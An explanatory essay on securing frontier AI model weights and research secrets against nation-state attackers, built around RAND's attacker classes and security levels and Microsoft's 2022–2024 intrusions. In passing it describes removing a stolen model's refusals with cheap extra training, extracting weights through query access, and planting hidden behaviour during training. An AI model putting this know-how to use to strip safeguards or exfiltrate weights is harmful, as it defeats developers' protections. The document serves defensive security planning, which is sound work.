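# Securing AI models against nation-states and other highly resourced attackers, and how this differs from defence against ordinary cybercrime

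## What a threat model is, and why states want AI models

Outsiders want AI companies' trained models, research and user conversations. Criminals attack these companies for money, as they attack hospitals and car makers, but governments have other reasons. Some governments have intelligence services with thousands of staff, can compel their own citizens and firms to help, and do not need any single theft to pay for itself. Defenders against such attackers use mostly the same tools as in ordinary computer security, but they rank the dangers differently, and a measure that stops nearly every criminal can be almost useless against an intelligence service.

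The ranking starts from a threat model, which is a statement of who may attack, what they want, what they can do, and which of them the defender chooses to try to stop. A small firm may decide not to try to stop a foreign intelligence service because it cannot keep one out, which is reasonable as long as the firm holds nothing the service badly wants.

Suppose an AI company keeps its best model on a server that only twelve engineers can reach, each with a password and a physical key that plugs into a laptop. Is that good security? Against a gang that buys stolen passwords in bulk and tries them on every company it can find, yes. The passwords open nothing without the keys, and the gang moves on. An intelligence service can find out who the twelve engineers are. It can offer one of them money, or threaten a parent who lives in the country it serves, and the engineer then logs in with the right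 password and the right key. The lock works exactly as designed and the model is gone. The server is the same in both cases, so nobody can say whether it is secure without first saying against whom. (Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, have built a scale for this, with five classes of attacker and five levels of security.)

### What a thief gets with the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and the finished set is, for practical purposes, the model. A frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best models when it is made, might have a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

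Someone who copies a model file avoids nearly all of the cost of making the model. The developer paid for the chips and electricity used in the final training run, and also for failed runs, collecting and cleaning data, and years of salaries. The thief still has to pay for chips to run the model on, software that fits its design, and people who can operate it. A gang of five would struggle to provide these, but a state with its own data centres and AI firms would not.

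The thief can also run the model without its safeguards. Many of these, such as filters that screen questions and answers, staff who look for abuse, and the power to close an account, operate on the developer's side and don't apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. These refusals are part of the weights, so the thief gets them too, but a little extra training on suitable examples is usually enough to remove them, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

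The owner also cannot undo the theft of a model the way it can cancel a stolen password. Because the original file stays where it was, the owner may not notice that a copy exists.

Theft is only one of the threats to an AI model. Security engineers usually work with three objectives. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read what they should not, and an attacker who copies the weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or systems without permission, which an attacker violates by slipping a hidden behaviour into a model during training. Availability means that the systems work when their owner needs them, and cutting the power to a data centre disrupts it. These objectives can conflict. For example, every extra backup of the weights makes the developer less likely to lose them but gives a thief another copy to target.

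### The criminal's sum

Ordinary cybercrime is a business, and one inequality describes most of it. A criminal attacks when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is the money that success would bring in, and *C* is the cost of trying, including tools, time and the risk of prison. The numbers below are invented. The gang demands a ransom of $2 million and expects three victims in ten to pay, so a successful break-in is worth $600,000 to it on average.

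| | Gang, ordinary defences | Gang, better defences | State, better defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Value of success | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected gain | $60,000 | $12,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of the attempt | $20,000 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| Expected profit | $40,000 | −$28,000 | $16 million |

With the better defences, a break-in is still possible, but the gang loses $28,000 per attempt instead of making $40,000. Because the gang has thousands of other companies to choose from, a company can avoid a good deal of crime just by being a less profitable target than the others.

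*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and the deception of staff. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. That percentage does not separate criminals from states, and states also exploit easy weaknesses when they find them.

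*G* is what the criminal can collect, which may be far less than what the victim loses. According to Constantin, Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, but we can't infer much from that figure about what the attackers earned. Model weights are an extreme case because they may be worth billions to their owner, but few buyers could run them, and most of the firms that could would risk ruin if they were caught with them. The criminal can try to sell the weights to a government, or demand a ransom and threaten to publish them.

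When a gang tries to make money from what it has stolen, it also usually reveals the theft to the victim, for example by demanding a ransom or advertising on a criminal forum. The victim can then start to repair the damage, and police can sometimes trace a payment.

A state that steals a model for its own use doesn't need to sell it and has every reason to keep the theft secret. In the table, the state spends a hundred times as much as the gang and still comes out ahead. It can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, thirty-five independent attempts give the state a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, for at most $140 million, whereas the gang would lose money on every try. To deter this state by cost alone, the defender would have to raise the cost of an attempt above $20 million or reduce the chance of success below 0.4%.

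Real governments calculate less neatly than this because they weigh embarrassment and retaliation, and much of what they want has no price. Some also want money. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the state, and in doing so they behave much like a criminal gang.

### How many serious attacks come from states

Some state operations would make no sense as crime, since causing a blackout, for example, earns the attacker nothing by itself. Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's security service, FSB Centre 16, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. According to Constantin, the NCSC estimated that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

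The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed that around 75% of them, or roughly 150, had links to state actors, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave the 75% figure in a lecture at RUSI in June 2026 and named Russia, China and Iran as increasingly targeting essential services. All three have denied earlier British accusations, William James noted in his Reuters report on the speech.

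The figure is not a share of all cyberattacks, and "linked" is a loose word. In a speech that April, reported by Tabahriti (2026), Horne called ransomware and other criminal threats the most common risk to organisations, but attributed most of the gravest incidents "directly or indirectly" to nation states. "Indirectly" presumably includes criminals whom a government hires or tolerates. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The typical victim therefore suffers something far less serious, and most organisations are right to plan for criminals first.

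AI developers are probably not among them. Horne was counting attacks on essential services, so his 75% doesn't necessarily apply to AI companies. But a government can want something other than money from either kind of target.

### What states want from an AI developer

A state's most obvious motive for stealing a model is to have the model itself. A country whose own developers are behind, or that cannot buy enough chips for a large training run, could catch up by copying a model in an afternoon. The advantage fades when the developer releases a newer model. To keep up, the state has to steal again or, better, stay inside the developer's network, which is one reason to expect intruders who stay for months.

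A state may also want to use a model without the maker's limits. It could open an account under a false name, but then the maker can see its questions, refuse some of them and shut the account. With its own copy, the state could work unobserved. The most obvious use is cyberattack. According to Constantin, the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends, and it considers China the state best placed to turn AI against critical infrastructure. Neither forecast depends on states stealing models. A state with good models of its own has less need to steal one, although it would still benefit from having the best model available without its refusals.

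Research secrets may stay valuable longer than any single model. They include training methods, experimental results and knowledge of which ideas failed, and a state's own laboratories can use them to build the next model. They are also harder to protect than the weights, which are one file with some copies, because they are spread across documents, chat messages and the memories of several hundred people.

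States may also want users' conversations with chatbots, which can include business plans, source code, legal troubles and medical worries. An intelligence service could read the chat logs for their content and search them for people to recruit or put under pressure. These logs could be stolen even if the company kept its model weights secure.

Finally, a state may want to delay or damage a rival's project, for instance by corrupting a training run or disabling a data centre. Sabotage compromises integrity or availability, whereas the other motives all lead to breaches of confidentiality. Because a saboteur doesn't need to steal anything, a defender who monitors only for large outbound file transfers would miss the attack.

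### Unpublished findings: the NSA's warning of December 2026

Research secrets used to be mostly about how to build AI, but they now include things that AI has discovered. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. According to the statement, as reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but there was no "immediate and widespread threat" so far. The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that should withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier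 AI* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms at risk.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement as the companies involved. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the affected systems must be replaced with ones built on different mathematics. The American post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

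Neither company reported that a foreign state had tried to steal the findings, so calling the findings a target is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they have the means. A state can wait ten years for a chance to open an archive that would be of little use to a criminal, and a mathematical shortcut might let it do so. It is unclear from outside how much these particular weaknesses would help. The NSA's guidance still allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap, which suggests that officials do not expect them to be broken soon.

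A finding of this sort is also much harder to guard than a terabyte of weights, because it may fit on a few pages or in the memory of someone who has read them. A spy might not even need the full method, since a good mathematician who learned which system is weak would know where to look. A state could also steal the unreleased model and use it on the same problem.

The findings will keep some value for years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. US government bodies have longer. Matishak and Martin reported deadlines of 2030 for keys and 2031 for digital signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for the whole migration. Traffic that an adversary records before a system migrates stays exposed afterwards.

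Secrecy may matter less than this implies. The two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a state that steals the findings gains only the time its own researchers would have needed to reach them. But even a year could be very valuable to a state with an archive of recorded messages while the migration is unfinished.

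## RAND's five classes of attacker and five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) supplied the terms commonly used to describe which attackers a company can keep out. It sorts attacking operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defences into five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The scale covers only theft of the weights, so a company could do well on it and still be vulnerable to sabotage, poisoned training data or the theft of research secrets.

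To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people: six national-security officials specialising in information security, six security experts from industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the published literature, they listed ways to steal weights and looked for a real case in which each had worked. A method with no public case could stay on the list if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several knew of non-public cases.

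The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They saw the draft scores, objected to some and debated them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. The scores are rounded and based on informed opinion. Nevo and colleagues call them a "center of mass" rather than an average. They set an expert's view aside only where real cases contradicted it.

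The scale has lasted partly because its terms mean the same thing for every organisation. General security frameworks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, now tend to let each organisation set its own requirements. That works well enough when a company is risking only its own money. But two AI companies could both call themselves secure and mean quite different things, and a government would have trouble telling which of them a foreign intelligence service could steal from. The classes also describe attackers by their people, time and money, which go out of date more slowly than hacking techniques.

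*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the five classes of attacker and proposes five further security levels for protecting research secrets. These build on the levels for weights. The paper suggests that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

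### The classes and the levels

The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
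| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | SL5 |

Each class describes a type of operation, so the same organisation can appear in several classes. A skilled gang that sends the same trick email to a million addresses is running an OC1 operation. If it spends months on one company, that operation is OC3. An intelligence service may run OC4 operations all year and reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The $4 million attempt by a state in the earlier table would be an OC4 operation.

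OC3 oddly puts a disgruntled researcher in the same class as a crime syndicate. The researcher has almost no budget but already has inside access. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore requires a company to defend against both.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, but the claims of protection are weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. For SL5, RAND says only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system stops most OC5 operations.

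### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

An attack vector is a route an attacker can use to get closer to the target. Nevo and colleagues list 38 of them in nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with its scores for OC1 to OC5 in order.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Scores, OC1 to OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
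| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into handing over access | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Stealing a secret on which a whole protocol depends | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Using existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 |
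| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Physical access | 7 | Getting at staff devices away from the office | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with services or equipment that the company buys | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

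A score stands for the chance that one operation succeeds: up to 20% for a 1, 20–40% for a 2, 40–60% for a 3, 60–80% for a 4 and more than 80% for a 5. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences and that the attacker is the one in the class who is best at that method. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights. Gangs get a 5 for tricking staff, but they might still need several more steps to steal the model, so their overall chance of stealing it could be lower than 80%.

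Many of these methods are cheap or mundane. In an appendix of real cases, RAND (2024) describes a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of Target, the American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Even air-gapped networks, which are supposed to have no contact with the internet, can leak. One expert said that tests on secret government networks of this kind found unintended communication about 300 times a year.

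The amateurs and lone professionals of OC1 and OC2 don't get the top score on any of the 38 vectors. OC3 gets it on two, OC4 on nine and OC5 on twenty, including every vector in the human intelligence category. A defender can't counter this range of attacks by being very good at one thing, since even excellent software security doesn't stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

### Illustration: twenty attempts at 5%

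Nevo and colleagues treat a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", yet it covers anything up to a 20% chance. A state can keep trying, as in the earlier example. If it mounts 20 independent operations with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. At the upper end of the score, with a 20% chance each time, twenty attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of nearly 99%. Twenty operations are a fifth of what a leading state can run in a year at the OC4 level.

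Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. A company that catches the third attempt may close the route that the other seventeen would have used, but a state that learns from each failure will have better odds on the next try. Even so, "infeasible" is a misleading term for an attack that has some chance of success and can be tried twenty times.

### What only states can do

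Nevo and colleagues count eight attack vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, but nine rows of their table fit that rule. The total is eight without military takeover, the only one of the nine on which OC4 also scores 1.

| Vector | OC1 to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control systems | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
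| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking into secure hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Hardly any of this is the normal work of a company's software security team. Candidate placement, for instance, means training someone and helping them get hired. A state can do this long before it has chosen a target, since many employers look for similar candidates. A background check may find nothing wrong, so the defender has to keep vetting employees after hiring them and make sure no employee can take the weights alone. RAND gives the example of Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed information on chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

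An attacker can also gain influence over the whole company, for example by investing in it and later proposing a partnership that requires it to use the partner's software. This triggers no security alerts because management has agreed to each step. The defence is to vet investors and partners, so the security team needs a say in decisions it would not normally see.

Evading physical controls means hacking the cameras, alarms and digital locks that protect a building. At SL4, RAND calls for human guards as well as digital systems on every route to the weights. Attackers who reach the machines can also defeat secure hardware. They can freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that the keys in them survive a restart, or aim a laser at a transistor to make a chip misbehave. A defender therefore has to control who gets near the machines, even when the keys are stored in chips built to protect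 them. At SL5, RAND adds armed guards to protect against an armed break-in. A company can do little to stop soldiers, so protection from an army has to come from the host government. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held staff who resisted at gunpoint.

I would read the low scores for criminals here as reflecting both their ability and their willingness to take the risk in order to steal a model. A gang with no obvious buyer is probably unwilling, but criminals evidently can do these things. RAND's own example of an armed break-in is a robbery in Chicago, where attackers overpowered a data centre guard and stole servers worth thousands of dollars. Its examples of evading physical controls include activists who got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras.

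The other three vectors are more technical. A backdoor is a flaw that someone has deliberately put into a product. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. A customer could follow the manual exactly and still have its messages read, so a defender needs to know who designed its security products and should not rely entirely on one of them.

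Side channels are unintended signals, such as radio emissions or changes in power use, that reveal what a computer is doing. Many experts think they are too slow to carry a whole model, but the key that unlocks an encrypted model is small enough to leak this way. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. At SL4 a defender keeps the machines away from windows, thin shared walls and untrusted devices, and at SL5 adds noise and time delays to hide the signals.

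Model extraction means working out the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. The experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible, so the 2 and the 3 in the table are uncertain. A defender can count and limit queries across all accounts, and alter the answers very slightly before sending them.

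The list leaves out access to zero-days in bulk, which may be a state's biggest technical advantage, because OC3 scores a 2 on it rather than a 1. OC4 scores a 4 and OC5 a 5. A second line of defence or a good monitoring program may well stop a gang with two zero-days, but a state with fifty can break those defences too. Some states have a steady supply. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

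### What an attack costs a state

People often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break into it. Nevo and colleagues point out that for a state, the relevant figure is the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more operation. The state has already paid for the exploit (a working tool that takes advantage of a flaw), or for the team that finds exploits, and will use it many times. So if an attack needs a Chrome browser exploit that costs $500,000, a company can't assume it is safe from a state that would gain less than that.

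A simple formula captures most of the argument:

marginal cost = *m* + *q* × *R*

Here *m* is the operation's running costs, including staff time, *q* is the chance that using the exploit exposes it, and *R* is the cost of replacing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is $20,000, *q* is 2% and *R* is $500,000. One more operation then costs the state $30,000 on average. Someone who buys the same exploit for a single job pays $520,000, about seventeen times as much. In the previous section's calculation for the criminal, the state's *C* would be $30,000.

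The definition of OC4 makes sense only on this reading. A budget of $10 million for a hundred people working for a year is $100,000 each, which would cover little more than salaries, so their tools must come from outside that budget.

Gangs also reuse their exploits, but a ransom demand prompts investigators to look for the way in, so a gang's *q* is high. A spy can keep *q* low for years. RAND cites earlier research that found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and an outsider's detection of it. If a defender could raise *q* to 50% in the example, the next operation would cost the state $270,000 instead of $30,000. Good detection is therefore worth more against a state than exploit prices suggest, even when it comes too late to stop the first theft.

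### What changes from level to level

At SL1 a company does best to buy ordinary security products and use a large cloud provider, because a system it builds itself is more likely to add flaws than remove them.

SL2 mostly means applying basic security measures everywhere. Staff log in with physical security keys, an outside firm tests the defences, and the company updates its software often and keeps the weights on a few monitored servers instead of on researchers' laptops. One forgotten server can undo these measures, so RAND emphasises finding blind spots. SL2 does not cover insiders, who remain one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

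SL3 adds defence against insiders and persistent gangs, and the priority shifts to reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could touch. The security researcher Mark Dowd says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding the actual bug is a detail. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Researchers would work with the weights only through software that limits what comes out, or in a sealed room with no network connection. Many common research tools would break because they assume full access.

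RAND's suggested limits on output show how hard it is to choose the right numbers. One example caps total output at 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for the one-terabyte model of the previous section. Another allows 50 approved researchers one gigabyte a month each, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, sixty times as much. RAND also warns that a copy with only four bits per weight works decently, and such a copy of this model would take up 500 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could steal it in ten months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one state might quietly take over their accounts. RAND does advise a wide safety margin.

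At SL4 the defender stops trusting software at the critical points. An attacker who can rewrite a program can get around any download limit it enforces, so RAND wants the limit built into the hardware, such as a cable that physically can't carry much data. Monitoring logs go over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. The defender also uses confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while the model runs. As of 2024, the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

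The security team also has to grow, from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4, including at least ten who have worked hands-on with state-level hacking, in attack or defence. The team can veto products and working practices even when this costs the company money.

SL5 emphasises isolation. Outside production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, nobody works on the system alone, and if the system fails, it stays down until someone can repair it within the security rules. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a design based on proven technologies that builders could use today, but it would limit connectivity and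 flexibility too much for most customers.

### Illustration: eight layers and one shared weakness

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the defender believes it would hold after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails. The required number rises because states hold stocks of zero-days, each of which may remove a layer.

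Suppose an attacker must get through every layer and has a 20% chance of getting through each one. Suppose also that the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator who holds the keys to all of them, and that the attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting it. These numbers are also invented.

| Layers | Chance of a breach, fully independent | Chance of a breach, with the shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
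| 2 | 4% | 4.96% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.16% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 1.00% |

With the shared weakness, going from four layers to eight lowers the chance of a breach only from 1.16% to 1.00%, whereas without it a breach would become 625 times less likely. Even a hundred layers would not bring the chance below 1%, so the company would do far better to spend the money on reducing the risk from the administrator.

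Experts told RAND's interviewers that even well-defended systems often have such administrators, a few people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement who have emergency access, some of whom know little about technology. At SL5, RAND would remove this access entirely, so losing a key would mean losing the data permanently. Other shared weaknesses can be harder to see. Two products from different makers may contain the same open-source code or run on the same chip, and a single zero-day in that code or chip would expose both.

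### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but argued over details at SL3. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, including OC5, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the spending on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted if the first group is right, and wasted at least against OC5 if the second is. In the second case, a company that wants to keep a model from the most capable states should perhaps not build it.

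Outsiders can't settle this from public evidence. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, a count of known attacks will miss the best ones, which is a reason to take the pessimists seriously, but nobody without a clearance can check the claim. Nevo and colleagues think their scores may well be too low, partly because so many operations stay secret. They also assume that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would have a much harder time preventing theft by its own government.

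The experts also disagreed on narrower points. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Some considered limits on output an excellent defence, while others thought they were useless and would cripple legitimate work. Many had a low opinion of honeypots, which are fake targets (such as a false copy of the weights) that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, though RAND includes them at SL3. The experts agreed that insiders are a danger, that basic systems need to be modern and well run, and that confidential computing is the next thing to pursue.

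Research secrets are easier than weights for weak attackers to get from staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 study rated human intelligence and careless staff as highly feasible routes to research secrets for every class from OC1 up. For weights, the 2024 scores gave OC1 and OC2 a 1 on every human intelligence vector. An amateur might pick up an idea by chatting to a researcher at a conference, but wouldn't get a terabyte of weights that way.

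All the scores for weights predate the AI hacking abilities of 2026. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and the five attacks specific to AI. They did not mark finding zero-days or breaking encryption this way. RAND expected only a few capable states to manage attacks on the foundations of encryption, but the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 cast doubt on that expectation.

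The scores for OC2 and OC3 are probably the least reliable now, because small groups have the most to gain from cheap expert labour. The class definitions have a similar problem, since ten experienced professionals working for several months was a sensible measure of effort when an attacker had to find and pay all ten. Someone with $10,000 and a capable model may now be able to do some of that work alone, and it is unclear whether such an operation should count as OC2 or OC3.

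## One company, a criminal gang and two state intruders: Microsoft, 2022 to 2024

Under RAND's classes of attacker, a state's intrusions should look more skilled than a gang's. Three intrusions at Microsoft allow a check against the same victim. A gang called Lapsus$ took source code in March 2022. In 2023, a group linked to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read government email. From November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service (the SVR), whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, read the email of Microsoft's own executives. The check is rough because the three groups attacked different parts of a very large company, and its defences changed in between.

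Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft and from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022 to study serious incidents. Microsoft has an interest in making its attackers sound formidable, but the Board questioned the company at length and got it to correct one of its public statements.

### Lapsus$: source code, stolen and published

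Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site that covers cybercrime, reported that the core members were between 15 and 21 years old and had a very small budget. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) found no evidence that any state was behind the gang, and no use of zero-days.

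The members usually got in with somebody else's login. They bought stolen passwords or paid employees for theirs, and offered as much as $20,000 a week for help from inside phone companies. If an account also needed a code sent by text message, they had the victim's phone number moved to a phone of their own. If the employee had to approve the login by tapping a screen, they sent requests until the employee approved one. They also called help desks and answered security questions, such as one asking for the victim's mother's maiden name.

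Microsoft said Lapsus$ took over a single account with limited access, but described the tactics only as matching the gang's usual ones. Microsoft's security team was already investigating the account when the gang boasted publicly about the theft. The team moved faster because of the boast and interrupted the intruders mid-operation. The gang then publicly released roughly 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 projects. Tech Newsday's *Lapsus$ claims Microsoft, Okta are its latest victims* (2022) reported that this included code for Bing but none for Windows or Office.

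Microsoft played down the loss, saying that it does not rely on keeping its code secret, but an AI developer could not say the same about its weights. Lapsus$ also casts doubt on the idea that criminals have little use for a stolen model. Leaked chats reported by Krebs on Security suggest that the gang's leader cared much less about ransom than about stealing and leaking source code from big technology companies. Someone like that might publish a model for the fame, and any government could then download it.

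### Storm-0558: a key to almost any mailbox

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs the token with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and log in without a password or second factor. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021.

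Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why this key, which should have opened only consumer mailboxes, also opened others. In 2018 Microsoft began using a single place to publish the data for checking consumer and business tokens. Its standard software checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When Microsoft moved its mail systems to this arrangement in 2022, the developers assumed that the software checked both.

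According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group could now read essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. It broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and officials preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

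The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alarm when the pattern of access looked odd. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. The Commerce Department did not have this licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which could not supply the older logs because it had never collected them.

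The first known access was on 15 May, about a month before the alarm. Microsoft's standard logs also went back about a month, so the intrusion may have started earlier, as one witness told the Board.

Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and the automatic snapshot of its memory (a crash dump) had captured the key by mistake. In this account, engineers then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 found it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. Lawfare, a website on law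 and security, wrote that the theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained a looser version, that some operational error had let the key leave the secure system.

Storm-0558 did compromise the engineer's account. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, a 5G company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the group used in 2021 to enter the corporate network and look for documents on identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this led to the theft of the key.

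The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage, and had no alarm for keys that were too old. Other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems after Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign in 2009 against Google and dozens of other companies. Google, for example, now records most of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject any it never issued. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora.

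### Midnight Blizzard: a guessed password

Midnight Blizzard got in by password spraying, or trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) reports that the group limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid lockouts, and sent its traffic through home internet connections to make it look ordinary. The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor.

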